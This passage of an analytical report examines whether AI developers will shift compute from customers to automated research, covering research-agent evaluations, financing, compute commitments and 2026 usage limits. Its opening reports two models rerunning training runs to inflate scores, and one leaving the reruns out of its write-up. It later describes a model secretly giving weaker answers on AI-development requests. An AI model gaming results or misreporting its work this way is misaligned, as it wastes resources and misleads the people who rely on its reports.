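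Both models also wasted compute by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show them reasoning that this would inflate the result. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. A developer that gave thousands of chips to such agents would lose compute to useless runs and then need people to find out which results were real.

The test covers one discovery, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Those models' scores are hard to interpret because their training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra did best by reproducing part of the method from its training data, but it still fell short of the original.

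Two other tests also found that agents were better at carrying out research than at coming up with ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, had agents work on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. No run produced a fundamentally new method, but the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how carefully they ran them. If models differ as much in frontier research, a developer has good reason to use its newest model for that work, since a weaker one would waste more compute.

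Agents do much better when someone gives them a clear target. Anthropic gave Claude agents a safety research problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

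How much this raises the value of research compute depends on how much of AI progress comes from new ideas. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, agents can make good use of many chips without inventing anything. METR's finding of a doubled pace, despite the poor results on invention, is some evidence for this view. But Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which agents do best.

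The developers' researchers seem to find the agents worth running. The Decoder reports that token output per researcher at OpenAI more than doubled with GPT-5.6. But this is only weak evidence of the agents' value, since researchers may be running many low-value jobs because they don't pay for the tokens themselves.

### What holds the value down

Research compute has diminishing returns on any given day, because a developer uses its first hundred chips to test its best ideas and the next hundred to test worse ones. Ideas also get harder to find over the years, as Cotra notes, so the same chips and labour produce less progress. The k/r formula covers only the first effect. If ideas get harder to find, k itself falls unless better agents keep raising it.

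Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If each takes a week and a researcher needs its result to design the next, ten weeks allow ten rounds. Doubling the number of chips allows twice as many experiments per round, but it doesn't add rounds unless the developer can use the extra chips to shorten each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn warn about this when interpreting their own multiplier, which measures time saved on the same chip rather than a halving of the number of chips needed.

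Good ideas may also be scarce. When agents mostly recombine known parts, a developer can run out of promising combinations before it runs out of chips. People then become the constraint, because they choose the problems and check the results. Anthropic says that doing research "now costs almost nothing in human time", though it still uses compute, and that people still have an advantage for now in judging what is worth doing. By April 2026, Claude's suggested next step was better than the researcher's in 64% of Anthropic's test cases. Anthropic had picked cases where the researcher's choice had turned out badly, so the result is weak evidence of how Claude compares with a researcher who chooses well.

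*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds the need to collect data from real-world experiments, and constraints that nobody has noticed because something else is currently slowing progress. A model that has to learn from laboratory work or months of use by people cannot learn faster just because its developer has more chips.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Even if the finding is correct, it doesn't show whether customers would lose compute. They needn't lose any if Anthropic expects new data centres to provide enough for its experiments, but they might lose a lot if it expects to have enough because it can always take more from serving them.

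### Limits on moving chips

The allocation rule assumes that a developer can move any chip at any time, but the developer may be unable to redirect the chips that cloud companies use to resell its models.

Suppose cloud partners in the invented example run 10 of the 50 units that serve customers, and the developer cannot take those units back. When k doubles, the developer still wants to cut total sales to 25 units, so it must reduce its own service from 40 units to 15. Its direct customers lose more than 60% of their compute, while the cloud partners' customers lose none. Even at a k of 1,000, outsiders would have the cloud partners' 10 units.

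The simple rule now fits OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft even less well. After a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts its models, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI would therefore lose no revenue share if Microsoft served fewer customers with those models, but it has no obvious way to claim the chips this would free.

Other chips are a poor fit for some kinds of research. A large pre-training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, while a developer can serve customers from small groups of chips in many places. Software written for one type of chip may also need reworking before it runs well on another, and Anthropic's fleet mixes chips from three makers. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025.

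This matters less for automated research than for pre-training. An agent's thinking is inference, which serving chips already do, and a small experiment may fit on a single chip, as every experiment in TasteVal did. Practice attempts in reinforcement learning also resemble customer requests. Serving chips could therefore support thousands of agents even if they were nearly useless for a giant training run. The more research consists of such work, the more easily a developer can use customers' chips for it.

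OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts, according to Epoch AI, and keeps them for several years. It owes the rent whatever it uses them for, so the current rental price should affect whether it rents more chips, but not how it divides the ones it has between research and customers. Contracts with customers can make it harder to move chips to research. A developer that has promised capacity to a business may have to pay compensation, or may lose the customer for good, if it breaks the promise.

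Chips are easier to move to research when they would otherwise be idle. A developer needs enough serving chips for its busiest time, so many of them may be mostly idle at night. Serving one more customer at four in the morning may require no additional chips, so the marginal value of a serving chip at that hour is close to zero. If customers need 50 units for half the day and 30 for the other half, the developer can give research 20 units every night, an average of 10 over the whole day, without refusing any requests. These hours best suit research that the developer can pause when traffic returns. Fewer chips are idle when customers are spread across time zones, and customers' agents that work overnight use chips that the developer's own agents could have used.

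### How others have made the argument

According to a forum comment under Parker Whitfill's name, developers could keep their best models for internal use, or limit how much outsiders can run them, if running AI researchers takes a lot of compute. The tokens that agents use still seem to be a small part of OpenAI's compute spending, so this condition probably holds only if the compute for experiments that agents start is also counted.

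In Tadepalli's version, agents make experiments more valuable, so the developer buys or reallocates compute for those experiments. This does not depend on agents being expensive to run. It is closer to what the allocation rule requires, but it leaves open whether the chips come from new data centres, other research or customers. Outsiders lose access only if the chips come from customers.

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a forum post about the companies' business models, argues that intelligence may be worth more in total if a developer keeps it to itself. For instance, an AI that predicts share prices could make one firm a lot of money. If ten firms have it, they compete most of the profit away, and the developer gets only part of what is left. The post predicts that companies will make more of their money from internal use, and cites as early evidence that they are keeping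 models internal for longer.

That argument works for trading and perhaps for a race to build better AI, where much of the value comes from being ahead. It works badly for most of what customers buy. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient notes loses nothing when another hospital does the same. The argument is also about secrecy and would apply even if chips were free, so a developer that followed it might withhold a model without giving research any more compute.

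All three versions give too little weight to what happens to sales as models improve. A model that is better at AI research is usually better at other paid work too, so customers will pay more for it. In the invented example with 100 units, if automation doubles k but each unit sold also earns twice as much, the developer still sells 50 units. If each unit sold earns only 50% more, it sells about 41. Sales fall to 25 only if customers gain nothing from the improvement. Compute moves from customers to research only if AI raises the value of the developer's research faster than it raises the value of everyone else's work.

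## Why developers keep selling

This year's sales pay for next year's chips. A developer that turns customers away to do more research now may therefore have to do less research later. The allocation rule leaves out this effect because it is based on a fixed pool of chips.

### The financing loop

In a hypothetical example, a developer rents a chip for $20,000 a year and can use it either for research or to serve customers, which would earn $50,000 a year. That revenue would rent 2.5 chips for all of next year, so the developer can have one chip-year of research now or 2.5 chip-years next year. Research now is the better choice only if a chip-year of it is worth more than 2.5 times as much as a chip-year of research next year.

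The threshold depends on what the chip would earn. If the last customers in the queue would pay only $30,000 for its time, the threshold falls to 1.5. If the chip serves free users, the developer loses no immediate revenue by moving it to research. Free users can take up a lot of chips. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around $4 billion on serving them in 2025, nearly as much as the $4.5 billion it spent on paying users. Free use is also OpenAI's main form of marketing, and the company has started showing some users ads, so cutting free use would reduce its revenue later. But the loop gives a developer much less reason to keep serving free users than paying ones.

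The benefit of selling also depends on next year's chip prices. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, $50,000 would rent the equivalent of 3.25 of this year's chips. But rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and at $26,000 a chip the same money would rent only 1.9. If the developer can't find any more chips to rent, the extra money won't give it more compute for research.

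### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has committed to spending so much on compute that it will need very large revenues, or very patient investors, for years. Published totals for these commitments range from $518 billion to $901 billion, partly because the company kept signing deals and partly because people counted different things.

The lowest figure comes from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story about a confidential draft of the prospectus. The public version of October 2026 left the total blank, so readers added up the contracts themselves. Tully counted seven contracts in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Anthropic then gave its own total in an amendment on 2 November and raised it in another on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes the second amendment.

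| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft (KSL) | Minimum spending over a decade with six partners |
| $542–567 billion | October prospectus (Forlini) | $417 billion of deals, plus $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 |
| $630 billion | October prospectus (Tully) | Seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment leases |
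| Up to $750 billion | October prospectus (Kahn) | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | October prospectus (Mowshowitz) | A rough total for all compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November amendment (Rijo) | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November amendment (EconoTimes) | Purchase and lease obligations, updated |

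Even the November totals leave out payments under agreements without a fixed value, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts at another $150–175 billion.

Anthropic can't cancel most of these deals. According to Tully, 70% of the value of the seven contracts, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in agreements that a party can still terminate or that depend on unmet conditions, such as a supplier's financing. The other $682 billion, or 76%, is firmer, though not all of it is unconditional. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

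These obligations push Anthropic to sell because it has to find the money to meet them, although the rent is the same whether the compute serves customers or research. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. In the prospectus, which Kahn quotes, the company tells investors that to meet its commitments it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

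According to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic limits this risk by planning for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are accurate, demand will exceed the plan about nine times out of ten. A company that plans this way is less likely to go bankrupt but more likely to run short of chips and have to choose between customers and research.

### Paying with investors' money

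A developer that can borrow doesn't have to wait for sales to pay for its chips. In the invented example, it could use its chip for research this year, then borrow $50,000 to rent the 2.5 chips next year. At 8.5% interest, it would owe $54,250 a year later, which it could repay by selling time on about 1.1 chips. Research now would then have to be worth only about 1.1 times as much as research two years later.

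Anthropic's suppliers have borrowed nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion.

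The loans still depend on future sales, because lenders expect to be repaid from Anthropic's lease payments. Suppliers who invest in Anthropic also want it to buy more from them. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion, with an option for up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion with Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Even the full $25 billion would cover less than a quarter of that commitment.

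Shares are more flexible because a company never has to repay them. In November Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO) (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another 147 million when the underwriters used their full option (Anthropic, 2026). Together these sales raised about $91.6 billion before fees, not counting a private placement.

Together with the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September, this comes to about $223 billion. If payments are spread evenly after the first year, that would cover the company's compute commitments until about the end of 2028 without any sales. The estimate ignores salaries and all other costs. The company would also need about $228 billion more by the end of 2030, which it would probably struggle to raise if it had stopped selling. Managers who thought a couple of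 years of research without customers would be enough could therefore pay for it with outside capital.

### What shareholders would see

Anthropic's shareholders would see a cut in sales in the next quarterly results, while any benefit to research might take much longer to show. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute took 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48% in the second. If Anthropic had moved chips to research and lost 25% of its third-quarter sales, with no change in its costs, compute would have taken 78% of revenue and the operating loss would have been about $4.8 billion instead of $567 million. Revenue per dollar of compute, a measure the company promotes to investors, would have been $1.29 instead of $1.72.

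Anthropic's shareholders couldn't do much by voting if the company withdrew outside access to its models. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. But shareholders can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and would hurt staff, who received $1.1 billion of their $1.7 billion third-quarter pay in shares.

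A developer's share price would not necessarily fall if it cut sales. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion, about 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors who pay that much are mostly paying for future sales. They also bought shares in a company whose prospectus, on Mowshowitz's reading, says that Anthropic will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If investors came to believe that research compute would bring in far more money later, managers could cut sales without losing their support.

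### When a lead favours selling

The choice also depends on how far ahead the developer is. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter essay from July 2026, distinguishes three situations:

- If one or two developers have a long lead, they should sell access to their models at a high markup.
- If several are roughly level, competition pushes down the price of access, so they should sell products built on their models.
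- If a developer has a narrow lead, as the essay says OpenAI and Anthropic did, it may do best to keep its newest model and use it to build products that competitors with older models can't match.

Only the third case threatens access, but a narrow lead may not last long enough for the plan to work. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only four months, and Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months. A new accounting or design program usually takes longer than that to win customers from an established one. A developer could keep its advantage by renewing its lead every few months, which automated research might make possible. Otherwise, it would give up sales during the only months when its model was the best available.

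Selling access to models may not be worth very much, however. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that in the four months after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI made about $2 billion from all its models after paying for the compute to serve them. It had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. A developer with plenty of outside capital might give up $2 billion for a real head start.

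This kind of withholding would free chips for research only if total use fell, since serving people who used the best model through the developer's own products would still take compute.

The first case is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a developer with a long lead and too few chips can charge a high price and serve few customers. It would still be selling its best model, but most people would be unable to afford it.

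### Where the customers would go

Customers who lose access to one developer's model can take their money to a rival, which then benefits from the financing loop. A developer that cut sales to win a race would therefore help fund its competitor. In the invented example, the first developer gives up the $50,000 that would have rented 2.5 chips next year. The rival earns that $50,000, spends $20,000 on a chip to serve the new customers, and can rent 1.5 chips for its own research with the rest.

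Rivals can take a withdrawing developer's customers only if they have chips to serve them. Cloud companies can serve them too, using open-weight models. Epoch AI thought in May 2026 that DeepSeek's open-weight models were not far behind in quality. It also estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. Much of the remaining compute was already used for other work, such as recommending posts, but its owners could move some of it to language models if customers paid enough.

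This alternative may shrink. In Epoch's illustration, if the two companies started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. If both then moved compute to research at the same time, customers would have far fewer chips to turn to. A developer would also be at less risk of losing customers if its rivals' models were too poor to replace the one it withdrew.

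### Contracts, feedback and politics

Contracts with customers are a small obstacle to withdrawing access. Most of Anthropic's revenue is not under long-term contract, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted services still to deliver. That is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The obstacle should grow, because Anthropic is offering discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years.

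The revenue those customers might bring in later is a better reason to keep them. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, according to Rijo, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A developer that turns away a fast-growing customer therefore loses much more than what that customer spends now. This incentive would weaken if spending levelled off, or if customers it had turned away came back as soon as the developer had spare chips.

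Customers also show a developer where its models fail. They try tasks that its own researchers would not think of, and their spending shows which improvements are worth making. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that customers would find it harder to switch if models could keep learning from their work. Selling would then become more valuable. But a developer can get plenty of feedback from a small group of customers, and its own staff may provide enough when the goal is a model that is better at AI research.

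Competition law gives customers limited protection. US antitrust law generally lets a company choose whom to deal with, though a dominant company faces more legal risk if it cuts off existing customers to weaken them as competitors. With five or more developers near the frontier, it would be hard to show that any one of them was dominant. The legal risk is therefore greatest for a developer with a long lead, and Big Technology also predicts that a developer in that position will keep selling.

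Political pressure could push a developer either to keep selling access or to withdraw it. A government might object to a private company keeping the strongest AI for itself, or it might prefer that to letting everyone use it. A developer could also reduce such objections by giving officials early access without releasing the model to anyone else.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly rejected hoarding AI. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he told an interviewer in July 2026, as quoted by Big Technology, and he called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". Breaking that promise would embarrass OpenAI, and critics inside and outside the company could quote it. But the remarks included no date, price or amount of use. OpenAI could release a model after a year of internal use, with tight usage caps, and still say it had kept the promise.

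Anthropic's legal purpose, according to its registration statement, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance that purpose against its shareholders' interests. Managers could cite the purpose to justify either giving wide access to a model or keeping it internal for research they considered more beneficial.

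### The best model or a good enough one

Most of these pressures give developers a reason to keep selling some model, but not necessarily their best one. A developer can pay the rent it owes with revenue from any model. To make the most money from its serving chips, it will sell whichever model earns the most per chip, which may be an older one. If an old model brings in $50,000 per chip, and a new one needs three times the compute for each request but sells at twice the price, the new one brings in only about $33,000 per chip. Releasing the new model would then reduce the money available for next year's research, unless customers would otherwise leave.

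Competition does more for access to strong models, but a developer may only need to sell a model slightly better than its rivals'. Suppose a developer sells a model that scores 100 on some test and has an unreleased one that scores 120, while its best rival sells one that scores 105. The developer may need to release a model that scores 106 to keep its customers, but it can reserve the 120 model for its own researchers until a rival gets close. If the rival is also holding back a stronger model, neither has much reason to release first. Outsiders can count on having the best model only when the leading developers have nearly equal models and at least one of them needs the sales.

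Customer contracts and antitrust law do little to protect access to a model that has never been on sale, because a developer that keeps it internal takes nothing away from existing customers. User feedback is a somewhat stronger reason to release the newest model, since complaints about an old one may concern faults the developer has already fixed, but a limited trial would provide much of the same information. Altman's remarks are about the best models, but customers can't enforce them.

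## Limits on models that are on sale

A developer that needs revenue can keep its best model on sale but limit how much each customer can use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all set such limits in 2026, mostly for people on free plans or monthly subscriptions. The companies usually blamed heavy demand, but some customers and investors suspected them of favouring their own products.

### How rationing works

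When someone sends a request to Codex, OpenAI's software first draws on the user's allowance for the current period, according to *Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026). Once that runs out, the software charges the request to credits the user has bought, and a user with no credits has to wait. Cohen, an OpenAI engineer, writes that if the company simply raised the limits, it would "run out of capacity to serve everyone".

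Many subscriptions have a weekly cap to limit total use and a cap on any five-hour period to spread that use out. Suppose a thousand subscribers each have a weekly cap of 100 units, and all of them want to use it up on Monday morning. The developer would need enough chips to supply 100,000 units that morning. A five-hour cap of 20 units cuts this to 20,000, and everyone can still use 100 units by the weekend. People who work in long bursts hit the five-hour cap first, while people who run the model all day hit the weekly one.

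A developer can also change how it measures usage against a limit. In May 2026 Google stopped counting prompts to its Gemini models and started measuring compute, based on the complexity of the request, the tools used and the length of the conversation, according to Quartz (2026). People who ask short questions may notice no difference, but someone who uploads large files can reach the limit after a few prompts.

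Peak-hour limits reduce users' allowances only when traffic is heaviest, so they mostly affect people who can't work at other times. With priority tiers, the developer serves its highest-paying subscribers first, so a shortage affects free users before anyone else. The developer can also raise the effective price of a model without changing the price list, by removing the model from subscriptions and charging per token. This usually affects people on the cheapest paid plan first.

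Two other methods limit particular uses of the model. A developer can stop subscriptions from covering use of the model through other companies' software, which affects people who run agents that way for a flat fee. Or it can use a classifier, a program that sorts requests by topic, to block requests on certain topics or give them weaker answers. This affects specialists in those topics, however much they pay.

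### Anthropic's limits in March and April

From 13 to 28 March 2026, Anthropic doubled the usage it allowed subscribers in each five-hour period, except on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. US Eastern time, its busiest hours (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Before the promotion ended, the company also made allowances run down faster during those hours. After days of complaints, an employee explained the change on X and estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Subscribers to the $20-a-month Pro plan were the most affected. About 2% of those on the much more expensive Max 20x plan would notice a difference.

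Weekly limits stayed the same, which suggests that the problem was a shortage of chips at busy times. A developer that wanted more compute for research throughout the week would have had more reason to lower the weekly limits.

Anthropic then used new capacity to reverse most of the change. On 6 May it announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The same day it ended the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers using Claude Code, doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and raised API limits for its Opus models. It announced no similar changes for free users, whose allowances it had also cut in March.

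On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their allowances through third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source program. In an email to customers quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), the company said the tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Subscribers could still connect the tools if they paid separately, and Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. The Decoder (2026) attributes the decision to flat-rate pricing, which works badly when agents send requests around the clock.

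OpenClaw's founders accused Anthropic of locking out open source. Anthropic sells a competing agent, Claude Code, and kept it in the subscriptions. Usage caps already limited what each subscriber could consume, whichever program sent the requests, so the strain alone doesn't explain why Anthropic singled out other companies' tools. But a developer may set its caps assuming that most subscribers will never reach them, and agents that run all night make that assumption unreliable. When Anthropic loosened its limits in May, it did not bring the third-party tools back.

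### Fable 5 and the cheaper plans

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of its earlier Mythos Preview. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that subscribers could use the model within their plans until 22 June. After that, they would have to buy credits to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it in their plans again.

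The US government interrupted this plan in mid-June by imposing export controls on the model because of security concerns, not a chip shortage. Anthropic restored global access about two weeks later, according to Bove (2026).

Anthropic then partly reversed its plan. From 20 July, Max and Team Premium subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Pro subscribers got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay API prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that Anthropic acknowledged difficulty managing demand and said it was investing in more capacity. A temporary bonus ended at the same time, which cut regular limits by 33%.

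The Decoder credits the partial reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed about as well as Fable 5 and cost a third as much. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) drew the same conclusion and wondered whether Anthropic would have to scale back training to find enough chips to serve Fable. He was speculating, but such a shift would move compute from research to customers because a rival had a good model on sale.

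The limits on cheaper plans were still in place in December 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* applies the same terms to the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2, apart from temporary launch offers, and free users can't choose any Fable model. Anthropic kept these limits even though it had bought about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter. Demand may have used up the new capacity, or Anthropic may have decided that it would earn more by using its best model to sell expensive plans.

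### The restriction on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a limit on helping people develop frontier AI, for example by building pre-training pipelines or designing AI chips. Under the first version of this limit, the model would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. The original wording, which Willison (2026) reproduces, cited recent models' ability "to accelerate their own development" as the reason.

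Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and policy experts objected strongly, mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this way. Within days, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Under the revised rules in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its apps pass restricted requests to an older Opus model and notify the user. The API blocks them and gives a reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback.

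Anthropic kept the restriction itself. It says it is concerned that Claude could speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets the policy as an attempt to stop rivals, especially in China, from using Claude to build competing models. The two motives are hard to tell apart because both lead Anthropic to refuse the same requests from the same companies. One section heading in the System Card even calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards".

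A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for the limits. Even if each affected request needed a hundred times the usual compute, together they would use only about 3% of serving compute. Anthropic would save less than that, because Fable still answered these requests under the first version of the limits, and Opus often answers them under the revised version.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI went further than rationing when it announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video generator. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who explained the decision with the words "As we focus and compute demand grows". The Information reported that staff had complained that Sora was a drag on the company's computing resources. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes a shortage of processing power for both research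 and commercial work at all the frontier companies.

OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's compute to a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a newsletter article, also reports that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day and had lost more than half of its daily users since its peak. A company short of chips would probably have closed Sora whether it wanted the compute for research or for better-paying customers.

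Altman told staff in a memo that closing Sora would free compute to run Spud, according to press coverage quoted by Parekh in *AI*. He expected Spud to be finished in "a few weeks". Any chips OpenAI moved before then probably went first to finishing, testing or using Spud in-house. So even moving compute from one product to another can give research more of it for a while.

OpenAI's limits on Codex look much more like a way to manage load than an attempt to reduce outside use. In April 2026 it reset users' limits to celebrate reaching 3 million weekly users, according to Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users* (2026), which a company trying to reduce outside use would be unlikely to do. In the summer it temporarily lifted the five-hour cap, then restored it in August for Plus subscribers but not for those on the more expensive Pro plan, who pay $100 or $200 a month.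 Mendes, in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*, quotes OpenAI's engineering lead as saying that the cap evened out the load and stopped newcomers from accidentally using up a week's allowance.

Google began rationing Antigravity, its platform for coding agents, soon after launching it. On 5 December 2025, Google gave paying subscribers priority and moved free users to a weekly limit (Google, 2025). In a later forum thread, *Only 60%, not good enough, team antigravity*, a Google representative cited "incredible demand" and announced weekly limits for everyone except Ultra plan subscribers. One user replied that Ultra subscribers were getting locked out too.

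In February 2026 Google cut off people who used their Antigravity accounts through OpenClaw. Google blamed "malicious usage" for degrading the service and mentioned "limited capacity", according to VentureBeat. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google reinstated the accounts on 27 February but kept the ban on third-party tools. The prohibited tools include Claude Code, a direct competitor. Users can still connect such tools to Gemini through an API key.

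Google reversed course much faster in May. A day after subscribers protested against Gemini's new limits, it reset everyone's usage for the week and permanently tripled the limits on paid plans, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Google couldn't have built a data centre in a day, so it must have had spare chips, taken them from another use or expected few subscribers to reach the higher limits. The original caps were therefore tighter than they needed to be. Google also raised Antigravity's limits twice, though Android Authority reports that users complained the limits were still lower than before Google first tightened them.

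### Was research the cause?

The table applies the three tests for a withdrawal made for the sake of research compute.

| Case | Did outsiders lose access? | Did compute move to research? | Did that cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, third-party tools, February | Yes, on subscriptions | No evidence | Capacity and product strategy more likely |
| Anthropic, peak hours, March | Yes, about 7% of users | No evidence | Unlikely; new chips eased it |
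| OpenAI, Sora, March | Yes, completely | Perhaps briefly | Better-paying products more likely |
| Anthropic, third-party tools, April | Yes, on subscriptions | No evidence | Pricing or product strategy more likely |
| Google, Gemini limits, May | Yes, briefly | No evidence | Unlikely; Google soon tripled paid limits |
| Anthropic, AI development, June | Yes, about 0.03% of traffic | Almost none to move | No |
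| Anthropic, Fable 5 on Pro, July | Yes, without extra payment | Unknown | Possible, but demand also fits |
| OpenAI, five-hour cap, August | Slightly | No evidence | Unlikely; weekly cap stayed |

Excess demand explains most of these cases better. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew fivefold in five months, to nearly $50 billion by June 2026. If each dollar of revenue needed as much compute as before, the company would have needed five times as much serving compute. Tripling it would still have left two-fifths of the demand unmet. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for growth near the bottom of its forecasts, which made a shortage especially likely.

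A company will ration its least profitable use first whether it has too many customers or wants chips for research, so the fact that customers on cheaper plans suffered most doesn't favor either explanation. Anthropic's response to new capacity is more useful evidence. It loosened customers' limits on the day it announced the Colossus 1 deal and said the new chips would directly improve capacity for Pro and Max subscribers.

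Research still contributed to the shortage, because Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models even when it struggles to serve customers. Less than a third of its compute spending went to serving in the first half of 2026. If compute was split in roughly the same way as spending, moving a tenth of the total from research to customers would have increased serving compute by at least 30%. That would probably have avoided some of the limits. Keeping compute for research when demand surges is milder than taking away compute that customers already use, but customers who hit the limits can't tell which of the two caused them.

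### Suspicions of self-preference

In April 2026 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted a time when "only the model creators have access to the most powerful models" and everyone else gets smaller, distilled versions. The Decoder notes that Casado is an investor in Cursor and sits on its board. Cursor makes a coding tool that uses Claude and competes with Claude Code, so Casado has direct experience of the problem and a financial interest in objecting to it.

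Two months later Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. It has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the most capable model it had trained. Casado's prediction had not come true at Anthropic by June, but the restriction on AI development created a smaller version of the gap Casado had described. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried the same. Anthropic replied that its classifiers are narrowly targeted and should not affect most AI research, but admitted that it had favoured broad coverage over precision to launch sooner.

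Customers had other reasons to be suspicious. Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be launch partners for Claude Design, then added so many features that the product competed with theirs. Figma withdrew, and its chief executive said Anthropic had been "not consistently candid". Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) lists earlier cases in which Anthropic cut off access. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy, and then OpenAI. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

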